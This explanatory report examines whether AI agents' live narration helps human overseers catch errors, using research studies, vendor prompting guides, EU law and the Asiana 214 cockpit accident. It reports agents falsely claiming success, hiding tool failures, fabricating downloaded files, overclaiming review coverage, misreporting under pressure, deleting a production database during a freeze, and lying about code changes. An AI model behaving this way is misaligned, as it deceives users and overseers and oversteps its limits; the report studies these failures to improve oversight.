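# Does real-time narration by AI agents improve human supervision?

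## What agent narration is and how its value can be measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as opening web pages, running commands or editing files, and chooses each step based on the last. Many agents also write messages as they work, stating what they are doing, have done or are about to do. This report calls these messages agent narration. The person who supervises the agent is its overseer, who in most consumer and programming products is also the user who set the task. Companies that build agents expect an overseer who can follow the work to catch mistakes before they do damage, and legislators have written a similar expectation into law for some AI systems. This expectation is plausible, but it depends on several separate assumptions about the messages and the people who read them, any of which could be wrong.

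Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a user who wants tickets to local museums. The agent first posts a plan, which the user can edit, for instance to insist on the museums' own websites instead of resellers. As the agent works, the interface shows a line of text for each action next to a live view of the browser, and it saves screenshots. The user can fold a finished group of actions into a short summary. The agent stops for approval before paying, and at the end it posts a "final answer" that recaps the job.

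Now suppose the ticket page opened on Sunday's date and the agent left it there. The line on the screen reads "Selected two adult tickets", which is true. A user who is half watching sees steady progress, reaches the payment request and approves it.

### The forms a report can take

Everything in that session appears as text in one panel, but the overseer sees the pieces at different times, and only some of them make the agent wait.

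| Form | When it appears | Does the agent wait for a reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan shown in advance | Before the first action | In some products, where the user can edit the plan first |
| Live step message | During the work, at each action or every few actions | No |
| Displayed reasoning | During the work, usually ahead of an action | No |
| Permission prompt | Just before one particular action | Yes, until a person approves or rejects it |
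| Action log | Grows during the work and remains readable afterwards | No |
| Closing summary | After the last action | No |

A permission prompt holds the action until someone answers, so the overseer may answer carelessly but can't answer too late. A live step message scrolls past whether or not anyone reads it. It doesn't delay the agent, but it is useful only if the overseer chooses to read it. Researchers have tested permission prompts and finished logs more often than live messages, and findings about one form may not apply to another.

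Action logs contain two kinds of entries. The software around the model can automatically record events such as a click, a file change or a screenshot. Other entries are self-reports, which the model writes about its own actions or results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the whole display, from plan to screenshots, a "trace", which is convenient but obscures the difference between the two kinds.

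Live messages may also be hidden once the work is done. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers that the interface collapses progress updates when the final answer appears, so the answer must make sense to someone who read none of them. An overseer who was away during the task will start from the closing summary, which may contain less detail than the narration did. For example, one sample instruction in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) tells a coding agent to leave attempts to build or test the program out of its final message unless the user asked for them or they block the change.

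### Who expects narration to help

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 white paper from OpenAI, makes the general argument under the heading of legibility. The more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the easier it can be for them to notice a problem and intervene, during the work or after it. Visible reasoning lets users spot an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal, helps with debugging, and builds trust where the agent deserves it. If developers also display what the agent receives from tools and other agents, users may be able to tell when an outsider is trying to manipulate the agent.

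OpenAI recommended a "ledger" of actions alongside this. A ledger covers far more actions than a person could approve one by one, and it hardly slows the agent down. But some of the review happens after the agent has acted, so the actions a ledger covers should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

The same document raises most of the objections. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, so reading it may give false security. The reasoning can also run to thousands of words per action, more than a person can follow. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards is likely to produce an invented explanation. Requiring approval is a weak check when there are many actions, because the person has to approve each one quickly. OpenAI left open how users could pick out the actions most likely to be mistaken from among many. This is most of the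 problem for narration, because a reader given a list that treats every step as equally important still has to find the likely mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, because they cannot list them all in advance, and people who review only the output miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues accept that live observation can help people spot mistakes early, but they doubt that people can keep it up, because the information to follow includes the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, changing plans and exchanges between components.

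Developers have meanwhile built narration into their products. In its August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) called the messages "tool preambles" and recommended them to improve the user's experience. Three months later, in the GPT-5.1 guide, OpenAI added that such updates help users supervise an agent's work more effectively. The sample instructions in that guide require the agent to give a plan before its first tool call, then write one or two sentences every few tool calls, and never go more than six steps or eight tool calls without an update. Each update must include at least one concrete outcome, such as something found or confirmed. The agent must also announce any change of plan and end with a checklist that marks every planned item as done or closed with a reason.

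OpenAI gave no measurements for the supervisory claim. It also recommended a fast first message because that makes the wait feel shorter, and its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives perceived responsiveness as the only reason for preambles. Helping someone supervise an agent and making the wait feel shorter call for different messages. For example, "I'm checking the ticket pages now" reassures someone who is waiting, but it gives them no way to notice that the agent has the wrong date.

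Users can now do more in response to live messages. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes mid-turn steering, in which a user sends a correction while the model is working and the model continues from what it has already completed. OpenAI also suggests in the guide that developers have the model ask for approval only once it has prepared a concrete result to review, and skip permission for reversible tasks. An agent set up this way interrupts the user less, so catching an early mistake depends more on the user choosing to pay attention.

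European law makes a related demand, but only for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without question. The article does not require narration, but step messages are one way a provider might try to meet the duties on monitoring and interpretation.

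These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, the Act will not require private end-users, such as the person buying museum tickets, to conduct oversight, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a 2025 seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

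The Act requires effective oversight but doesn't say how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover such a requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes the duty to enable awareness of automation bias as hard to enforce, and faults the law for paying too little attention to design and context as causes of over-reliance. A provider could satisfy the wording with a scrolling panel and a stop button without anyone knowing whether either helps people stop errors.

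### From a message to an intervention

Narration should produce situation awareness, a term from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines in settings such as cockpits and control rooms. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future.

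At the museum's ticket page, perceiving means seeing that the date field shows Sunday. Comprehending means realising that this conflicts with the request for Saturday. Projecting means foreseeing that the second click from now will pay for tickets that may not be refundable. Typical step messages help with perception but leave comprehension and projection to the reader, though a plan shown in advance can help with projection. Extra messages also take up attention and working memory, which Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, presented as the critical limits on how well operators take in and interpret information.

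Langer and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (being able to know the relevant facts), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Narration can supply the first. To stop an agent, a supervisor also needs a stop button and time to press it, which other parts of the design have to provide.

For narration to stop an error, then, four things have to happen in order.

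The agent's report must be accurate about the step that went wrong, including the relevant details. "Selected two adult tickets" contains no false statement, but it fails because it omits the date. Agents also make false statements. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the log showed three items added to a shopping cart and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.

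Next, the overseer must notice the report, which means having it on the screen and taking in what it contains.

The overseer must then recognise the error. Someone can read "Sunday" carefully and still not connect it with a request typed ten minutes earlier. In programming, the difficulty is often a lack of expertise. A user may read that the agent changed a database setting and not know whether the change was wise.

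Last, the overseer must be able to act in time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company deploys an agent, not only on the underlying model. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent reported the deletion in plain words, but the founder learned of it only once it was complete, too late to prevent it.

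Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Say that reports of faulty steps contain the telling fact 90% of the time. The overseer notices half of those reports, recognises the error in 60% of the ones noticed, and acts in time in 80% of the cases recognised. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216,

so narration leads the overseer to stop about a fifth of the errors. None of the four figures looks disastrous by itself, and yet nearly four errors in five get through.

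The product can never exceed its smallest factor. With noticing at 0.5, perfect performance everywhere else would still stop only half of the errors. A gain of ten percentage points also helps most when it goes to the smallest factor. It raises the result from 21.6% to 25.9% if applied to noticing, compared with 25.2% for recognition, 24.3% for timely action, and 24.0% for accuracy. In this example, a developer would therefore stop more errors by getting a few more messages read than by making every message accurate.

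The arithmetic is exact only if each figure is measured on the cases that passed the previous link. Multiplying averages from separate studies gives the wrong result because the links are not independent in practice. For example, suppose half of all errors are conspicuous and half are silent, meaning that they trigger no failed test, warning or other visible sign. The overseer notices 90% of the accurate reports on conspicuous errors and would recognise 90% of those errors on reading about them. For silent errors, the figures are 10% and 30%. Average noticing is still 50% and average recognition still 60%, as before. The overseer now stops 30% of all errors instead of 22%, but this average combines 58% of the conspicuous errors with only 2% of the silent ones, for which narration is most needed.

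Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of narration's value. An agent that misreads a web page is likely to act wrongly and describe the page wrongly as a result. Its messages might be accurate for 99% of all steps but for far fewer of the faulty steps, which are the only ones that matter here.

Changing one link also changes the others. Suppose a developer makes the messages longer, so that 98% of reports on faulty steps contain the telling fact, but the overseer tires of reading and now notices 40% of them instead of 50%. The result falls from 21.6% to 18.8%. Habituation, a weakening response to a signal that keeps coming without consequence, would also reduce how many the overseer notices. An overseer who takes longer to recognise an error also has less time to stop it.

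### Measuring whether the overseer does better

People can also catch errors by watching the browser or running the code, so the value of narration is the difference between the share of errors they stop with it and the share they would stop without it. If the overseer in the first example would have stopped 15% of the errors without the messages, narration added 6.6 percentage points. The difference could be negative if reading the messages took the place of looking at the page. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that faces the same tasks and errors without the messages, or with a different form of report.

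A study also needs to include correct actions, so that it can measure false alarms as well as hits. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the overseer wrongly rejects or stops. A person who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless as a supervisor. If every task contains a planted error, researchers cannot tell this person from an expert.

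Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates. It treats each action as leaving the overseer with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Impressions vary. For correct actions they form a bell curve, and for faulty actions they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards suspicion. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

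d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell faulty actions from correct ones.

In a hypothetical comparison of two ways of presenting an agent's work, overseers using the first catch 60% of the errors and wrongly stop 10% of the correct actions, while overseers using the second catch 80% and wrongly stop 28%. For the first, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and for the second, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.58), or about 1.4. Overseers catch more errors with the second because they are more suspicious, but they tell good actions from bad no better, and perhaps slightly worse. Their threshold has moved while the curves have stayed roughly the same. If the hit rate had risen to 80% with false alarms still at 10%, d′ would have risen to about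 2.1, and one could say that the new display helped overseers distinguish errors from correct actions.

In a run of 1,000 actions with 50 errors, the more suspicious overseers catch 40 errors instead of 30, but they also stop 266 correct actions instead of 95. Whether catching ten more errors justifies 171 more needless interruptions depends on the stakes. It may well do so before a payment or the deletion of a database, and a display that only makes people more suspicious at such moments would still be useful. It is clearly not worthwhile for opening web pages, and users who have to interrupt the agent that often all day will probably stop doing so.

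The formula for d′ fails when someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. This happens often enough in small studies that researchers have to apply a correction. Live supervision also has no natural unit for counting these responses, so researchers must decide whether each click, each step of the plan, or only the whole task counts as a chance to object. The false-alarm rate will depend heavily on that choice.

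Neither rate measures when the overseer objected. For live narration, time to intervention matters as much as the decision to intervene or not, and it is best measured from when the error becomes visible to when the overseer stops or corrects the agent. An average in seconds can mislead because deadlines differ so much. Thirty seconds is plenty of time to correct a wrong date on a form, but too long to stop a command that deletes files immediately. The share of interventions that come before the action becomes irreversible is a more informative measure.

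The remaining measure is calibration. Overseers are well calibrated if about 80% of the judgements they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be right. Calibration matters because an overseer who feels unsure may open the page and look, while one who feels certain moves on. Narration can plausibly raise confidence just by making the agent seem orderly. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve participants a redesigned display, the participants found errors faster, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). On the errors they missed, their confidence that the agent was right went up by 0.85.

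## Whether an agent's account matches what it did

In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked an agent to order a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items, but the cart held only two. The participant noticed the log message, understood it and believed it, but could have checked it against the live browser view open beside the log. The pizza order was the easiest of the study's three tasks, and the other eight completed attempts at it succeeded.

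The way agents produce messages allows their accounts to differ from their actions in several ways. At each step, the model writes some text for the reader, such as "Adding fries to the cart", and an instruction for the surrounding software, such as a click at a certain point on the page. The software carries out the instruction and may store its own record of it. It then returns a result, which may be a new screenshot, the output of a command or an error, and the model writes the next message. The model therefore often describes an action before it happens, and if the click fails, the description stays on the screen unless the model corrects it. In some products, a further model call condenses a group of steps into a summary, working partly from the first model's messages.

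A separate record made by the software avoids some of this, but only if it includes the relevant information. A log of clicks could have shown three clicks on three "add" buttons, and only a record of the cart's contents would have revealed that an item was missing.

### Success that nobody checked

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding session in which a user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and stated that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code split the database commands into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did. The agent had made the edit it described, but it had not established that the edit worked.

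Agents often claim to have completed a task they failed, when they could have avoided the mistake by looking again. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on controlling robots. When an attempt failed, Claude Code still claimed completion 82.1% of the time and Codex 70.9%. They made most of these false claims without taking another look at the scene. A separate model that saw only the last images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so those images usually contained enough evidence of the failure. A robot can complete every movement it was told to make and still leave the object in the wrong place. Having the software report each failed action lowered the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

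The figures for software tasks are similar. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where a program can check the final database state. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Some agents had looked up information, changed nothing and declared the job done. The problem was worse on easier tasks, which overseers are presumably least inclined to check.

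The most detailed figures for desktop work come from Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*. They ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer jobs such as editing a spreadsheet or an image. The agent fully solved 290. It claimed success in 64 of the 71 failures, and in 61 of those claims it mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failures, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent had a command for declaring failure and never used it in about 9,100 calls.

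In these runs, the agent's claims of success gave the overseer almost no information about whether it had succeeded. The agent claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them, or 80.7%. An overseer who read no reports and knew only the agent's overall success rate would have put the chance of success at 80.3%. An overseer who objected whenever the agent didn't claim success would have caught 7 of the 71 failures and wrongly rejected 23 of the 290 successes, which gives a d′ of about 0.1.

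Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that does without the agent's verdict. At every step it computes a score, S, from six signals. These include how much text the model has written, whether the timing and length of the step depart from what is normal in successful runs, whether the screen is showing anything new, and how often the model's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach". The alarm then keeps a running total:

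W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5).

Because of the deduction of 0.5 and the floor at zero, one odd step soon fades from the total, while a long series of them adds up. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, which the researchers set, using only successful runs, to keep false alarms under 10%.

At that setting the alarm caught 42.3% of the failures and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs, for a d′ of about 1.3. It typically went off 31 steps before the end, early enough for someone to step in. The alarm did far better than the agent's own verdict but still missed more than half of the failures. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that spanned several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks. The failed runs it missed tended to end quickly, without repetition or other odd behaviour, and with a confident false claim. Silent errors are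 therefore hard to detect from the outside as well. The study covers only one agent and one benchmark, and 71 failures is not many to divide by type of task.

How the software asks for the verdict may also affect how often agents wrongly claim success. *CodeActionBench* (2026) told agents that control robots through code to end each attempt with a yes-or-no statement of whether it had succeeded. On failed attempts, the three agents wrongly claimed success 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of the time, well below the 90% in CURA. They correctly reported failure in 70.0%, 29.3% and 36.8% of those attempts, and gave no verdict in the rest. The models and tasks also differ from CURA's, so the gap can't all be attributed to the yes-or-no question, but adding one is easy for a developer to try.

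The reason agents claim success so readily is less clear. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some agents reported success after making no progress. It suggests that the model may have misjudged the state of the task, or may use the report as its default way to stop. Giving the agent a better view of its results would help if it had misjudged the task, but would do little to change a default. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of strategic deception in their runs.

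### Failures and gaps left out

In other experiments, the agent received an explicit error message and said nothing about it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, called this "agentic upward deception", after the way some employees hide bad news from their superiors. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was broken, such as a missing tool or file, and put no pressure on the models to lie. When the tool for reading a file was disabled, the agents answered anyway, without mentioning the failure, in an average of 62.5% of cases. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote one and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases.

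GPT-5 was an exception on that last task because it consistently labelled the files it had made up as synthetic. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report anything unusual, the models' concealment rates fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

Newer models report more accurately under neutral conditions, but the improvement is fragile. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran each task once with routine instructions and once with an added inducement, such as a warning that a missed deadline could get the agent replaced or a sign that nobody would check anything except whether the attachments were complete. On tasks that required the agent to use tools and report the results, the nine models misreported in 2% to 24% of neutral runs and 27% to 81% of induced ones. The benchmark's long tasks are the closest to live narration because they include progress reports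 along the way. On these, the rates were 1.5% to 58% in neutral runs and 48% to almost 100% in induced ones. Xu and colleagues wrote these situations to provoke deception, so the induced rates show how easily inducements lead the models to misreport, not how often a user would encounter the problem.

An account can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. Each model could take in a whole collection at once, and nothing was broken. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews the agent falsely claimed to have covered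 everything, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in about 20% it disclosed the gap.

The models differed in how they misled. Claude Opus 5 always addressed coverage in its reports, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. Anyone who checked only for false statements would rate Grok's reports highly. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

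Decisive details can also be lost in summaries. Agents now often delegate parts of a job to subagents, other model instances that do the work and report back. The main agent then summarises work for which it may have only a report. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When they required several models to delegate, coverage improved, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. Mitchell and colleagues likewise say that when a system divides work among a planner, an executor and an evaluator, critical information can get lost between these components before any person sees the output.

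The best estimate for ordinary use comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared 435 randomly selected work reports from real coding conversations with the session records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They counted both claims that went beyond what the record supported and claims that the record contradicted, so the share of reports with an outright falsehood must be lower. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded, 69% of the disputed claims overstated how far the task had succeeded.

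Asking the agent directly is an unreliable way to settle such doubts. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent changed a program and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One case does not show how often this happens, and OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for the agent's behaviour.

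### Reasons that did not drive the choice

Narration often includes a reason, such as "I'm choosing this vendor because it has the best reviews." A supervisor can tell from a log which vendor the agent chose, but not whether the reviews influenced the choice.

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints towards a particular answer, such as a user's stated opinion or information hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint as an influence. It did in 89.9% of these cases for the best model and 39.7% for the worst. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% across all the models for answers changed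 by a user's opinion.

Young also found a gap that matters more for narration. By keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, the working they produce before answering, but in only about 28.6% of their answers. Agents' step messages and closing summaries are, like answers, addressed to the user. The gap may not carry over from quiz questions to agents, but if it does, overseers are reading the text that is less likely to include acknowledgements. Keyword counts are also crude, and in earlier work on the same cases Young found that the measured rate could shift by 13 percentage points depending on the classification method.

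*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating reasoning as unfaithful because it omits a hint. Such reasoning may only be incomplete, since no written explanation lists every influence. In the paper's experiments, the model mentioned some kinds of hint more often when it had several chances to write out its reasoning, which suggests that the hint had influenced it even when the text left it out. This is a fair point about what happens inside the model, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who usually sees one version of the reasoning and can't respond to an influence that it omits.

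### What the words add to the record

Self-reports can still be useful because they state what the agent intended, which a raw log does not. A log might show that the agent clicked on the 14th in a calendar. If the message beside that entry reads "Choosing Saturday" and the 14th is a Sunday, the overseer can see a mistake that the click alone would not reveal. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) makes a similar case for the descriptions agents attach when they submit code for review. These descriptions give the purpose and scope of the change, which the reviewer can compare with the code.

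CURA describes an agent that edited a document exactly according to its plan, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1, whereas the same agent scored 0.99 when the plan had the correct content. Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the agent's behaviour to distinguish the two runs, so catching the error would have required reading the plan.

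What an agent writes while working can also reveal more than its final verdict. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning, then declared the task done. Similar phrases appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. They averaged 25.6 per failed run and 3.5 per successful run, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. This is the best evidence here for live narration, but it concerns the agent's raw reasoning, and a product that shows users a tidied version may remove these phrases.

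Software can do some of the comparing. One signal that Kumar and colleagues tested flags steps where the model writes that it will try something different and then repeats a recent action. Detecting this requires both the model's words and the record of its actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a finished report into separate claims and looks for support for each in the session's records. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The checker also needs to see enough of the record. In CURA, a model that judged runs from a single screenshot did no better than chance.

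### Reading a false account carefully

Most overseers don't have such a detector, so they have to decide for themselves when to check an agent's work against its report. Yang and colleagues argue that a false report reassures people, who then accept unfinished work without checking it. The direct test would give one group a false report and another group no report, but researchers do not seem to have run it.

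Suppose that an overseer who receives no report inspects the result in 40% of runs and finds any error that is there. When a report says that all is well, the same person inspects only 10% of the time. When a report discloses a failure, the person always acts on it. If the agent discloses a share r of its failures and reports the rest as successes, the overseer catches

r + 0.1 × (1 − r)

of them. This exceeds 40% only if r is above one third. An agent that disclosed a fifth of its failures, about the rate at which the models in Smyth and colleagues' study disclosed incomplete reviews, would leave the overseer catching 28%. With an agent that never disclosed any, the figure would be 10%.

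The break-even point depends on how much a reassuring message reduces checking. If inspections fell only from 40% to 35%, an agent would need to disclose just 8% of its failures for its reports to help. With the larger drop, an overseer who read and believed every message would catch fewer failures than the 40% caught by one who ignored the reports.

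## Whether people notice announcements: evidence from aircraft cockpits

Even if everything an agent wrote were true, the overseer would still have to notice it. Aviation researchers have studied this problem for more than thirty years, because a small display in front of each airline pilot shows changes in the autopilot's behaviour. Software generates these reports directly from the state of the system, so they are far more reliable than an agent's description of its own work. Pilots are also trained professionals whose duties include reading them. Cockpits should therefore be one of the most favourable settings for machine reports.

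### Modes and the display that announces them

A mode determines what the automation controls and what it aims for. On the Boeing 777, for example, the autothrottle moves the levers that set engine thrust. In speed mode (SPD), it adjusts thrust to keep the airspeed the pilots have selected. In thrust mode (THR), it applies whatever thrust the current climb or descent requires. In hold mode (HOLD), it cuts power to the motors that move the levers and leaves the levers where they are. Other modes govern whether the nose points up or down and which way the aircraft turns. Modern flight-guidance systems typically have more than 20 modes.

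The flight mode annunciator is a strip at the top of each pilot's main display that shows the active modes as short codes. When the autothrottle enters hold mode, the code changes from THR to HOLD, and a green box surrounds the new code for ten seconds. Boeing added hold mode as a convenience. Roger Cox, who led the operational side of a US investigation described below, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily. In hold mode, they can move the levers without disengaging it.

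A mode error occurs when someone acts in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, note that the first research on such errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which responded only to the user. Cockpit automation also changes mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe condition, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

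Their example is a crash at Bangalore. The aircraft was in "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. One of the three ways to enter it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did not realise that the aircraft was that close, and so did not expect an ordinary adjustment to change the mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

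### A correct announcement that changed nothing

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just short of a runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. A trainee captain was flying, an instructor was monitoring, and a relief first officer was observing from a third seat.

The aircraft was too high, and the trainee selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and this override put the autothrottle into hold mode. Albright (2020), in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the timeline that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) drew up from the flight recorders:

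| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 84 | The automation enters flight level change and starts to climb |
| 77 | The thrust levers reach idle, and HOLD appears in a green box |
| 67 | The ten seconds of the green box end, but the word HOLD stays |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at its target speed of 137 knots, with the engines still at idle |
| 27 | Airspeed falls below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing |
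| 19 | At 219 feet and 122 knots, the lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is far too low |
| 11 | An alarm chimes at 114 knots |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the seawall at 106 knots |

The trainee made a mode error, waiting for the autothrottle to add thrust as the aircraft slowed to 137 knots. It would have done so in speed mode, but it was in hold mode and did nothing. The word HOLD was on both pilots' displays for about 72 seconds, and none of the three people in the cockpit noticed the change. The NTSB remarked that pilots frequently miss changes on the annunciator, especially unexpected ones (quoted in Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*).

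This crew could notice a mode change when they expected one. About two and a half minutes before the switch to flight level change, the instructor had called out a switch to vertical-speed mode within a second or so. Nobody announced the later switch, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at the time, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation.

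A pilot who noticed the word HOLD might still not have recognized the danger. The display had also shown HOLD for at least two minutes earlier in the approach, when it was harmless because the autopilot was controlling airspeed by raising and lowering the nose. After the trainee disconnected the autopilot, HOLD meant that no automatic system was controlling airspeed. To understand this, a pilot had to connect HOLD with the autopilot being off and know how the autopilot and autothrottle interacted.

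The trainee did not know this, and said in interviews after the accident that the autothrottle was always working and would resume control of the speed once a pilot let go of the levers. Investigators asked four other Asiana pilots how the autothrottle would behave after a similar sequence of actions. Two correctly answered that it would go into hold mode, one thought it would stay in speed mode, and one did not know. Three years before the accident, a US aviation regulator's test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed to find that the similar system on the Boeing 787 did not maintain speed in hold mode. Even if the trainee had read the word HOLD, they might still have waited for the autothrottle to add power.

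The trainee did react to the unwanted climb within about three seconds. The nose had come up and the thrust levers had moved forward, which is much harder to miss than a four-letter announcement. The loss of speed control was harder to notice because the levers stayed still when they should have advanced. Someone overseeing an agent faces the same difficulty when the agent mistakenly skips a step.

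The instructor responded to the alarm, moving the levers about four seconds after it sounded. That was too late because engines take time to build up thrust. The NTSB's tests indicated that the aircraft would probably have avoided the ground if the crew had abandoned the landing as soon as the alarm sounded. Boeing had designed the alarm for cruising flight. The NTSB said that an alarm for the approach might need to account for altitude and the engines' response time as well as airspeed.

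According to KQED, Asiana wanted the NTSB to recommend an audible warning for when the autothrottle stops maintaining speed. Such a warning could have sounded more than a minute before impact. But the autothrottle also enters hold mode in ordinary descents, so an alarm tied to the mode alone would often sound when nothing was wrong. People absorbed in a difficult task can also fail to hear an alarm, which psychologists call inattentional deafness.

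### What pilots expected to see

An accident shows that a failure can happen but not how common it is. Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator, on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft of this kind for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training to fly them. The researchers built in events to reveal what the pilots understood and asked them questions during the flight.

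Just before take-off, each pilot was asked how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward until the speed reaches 64 knots, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. The other four included disconnecting it, but one of them could not explain why it mattered.

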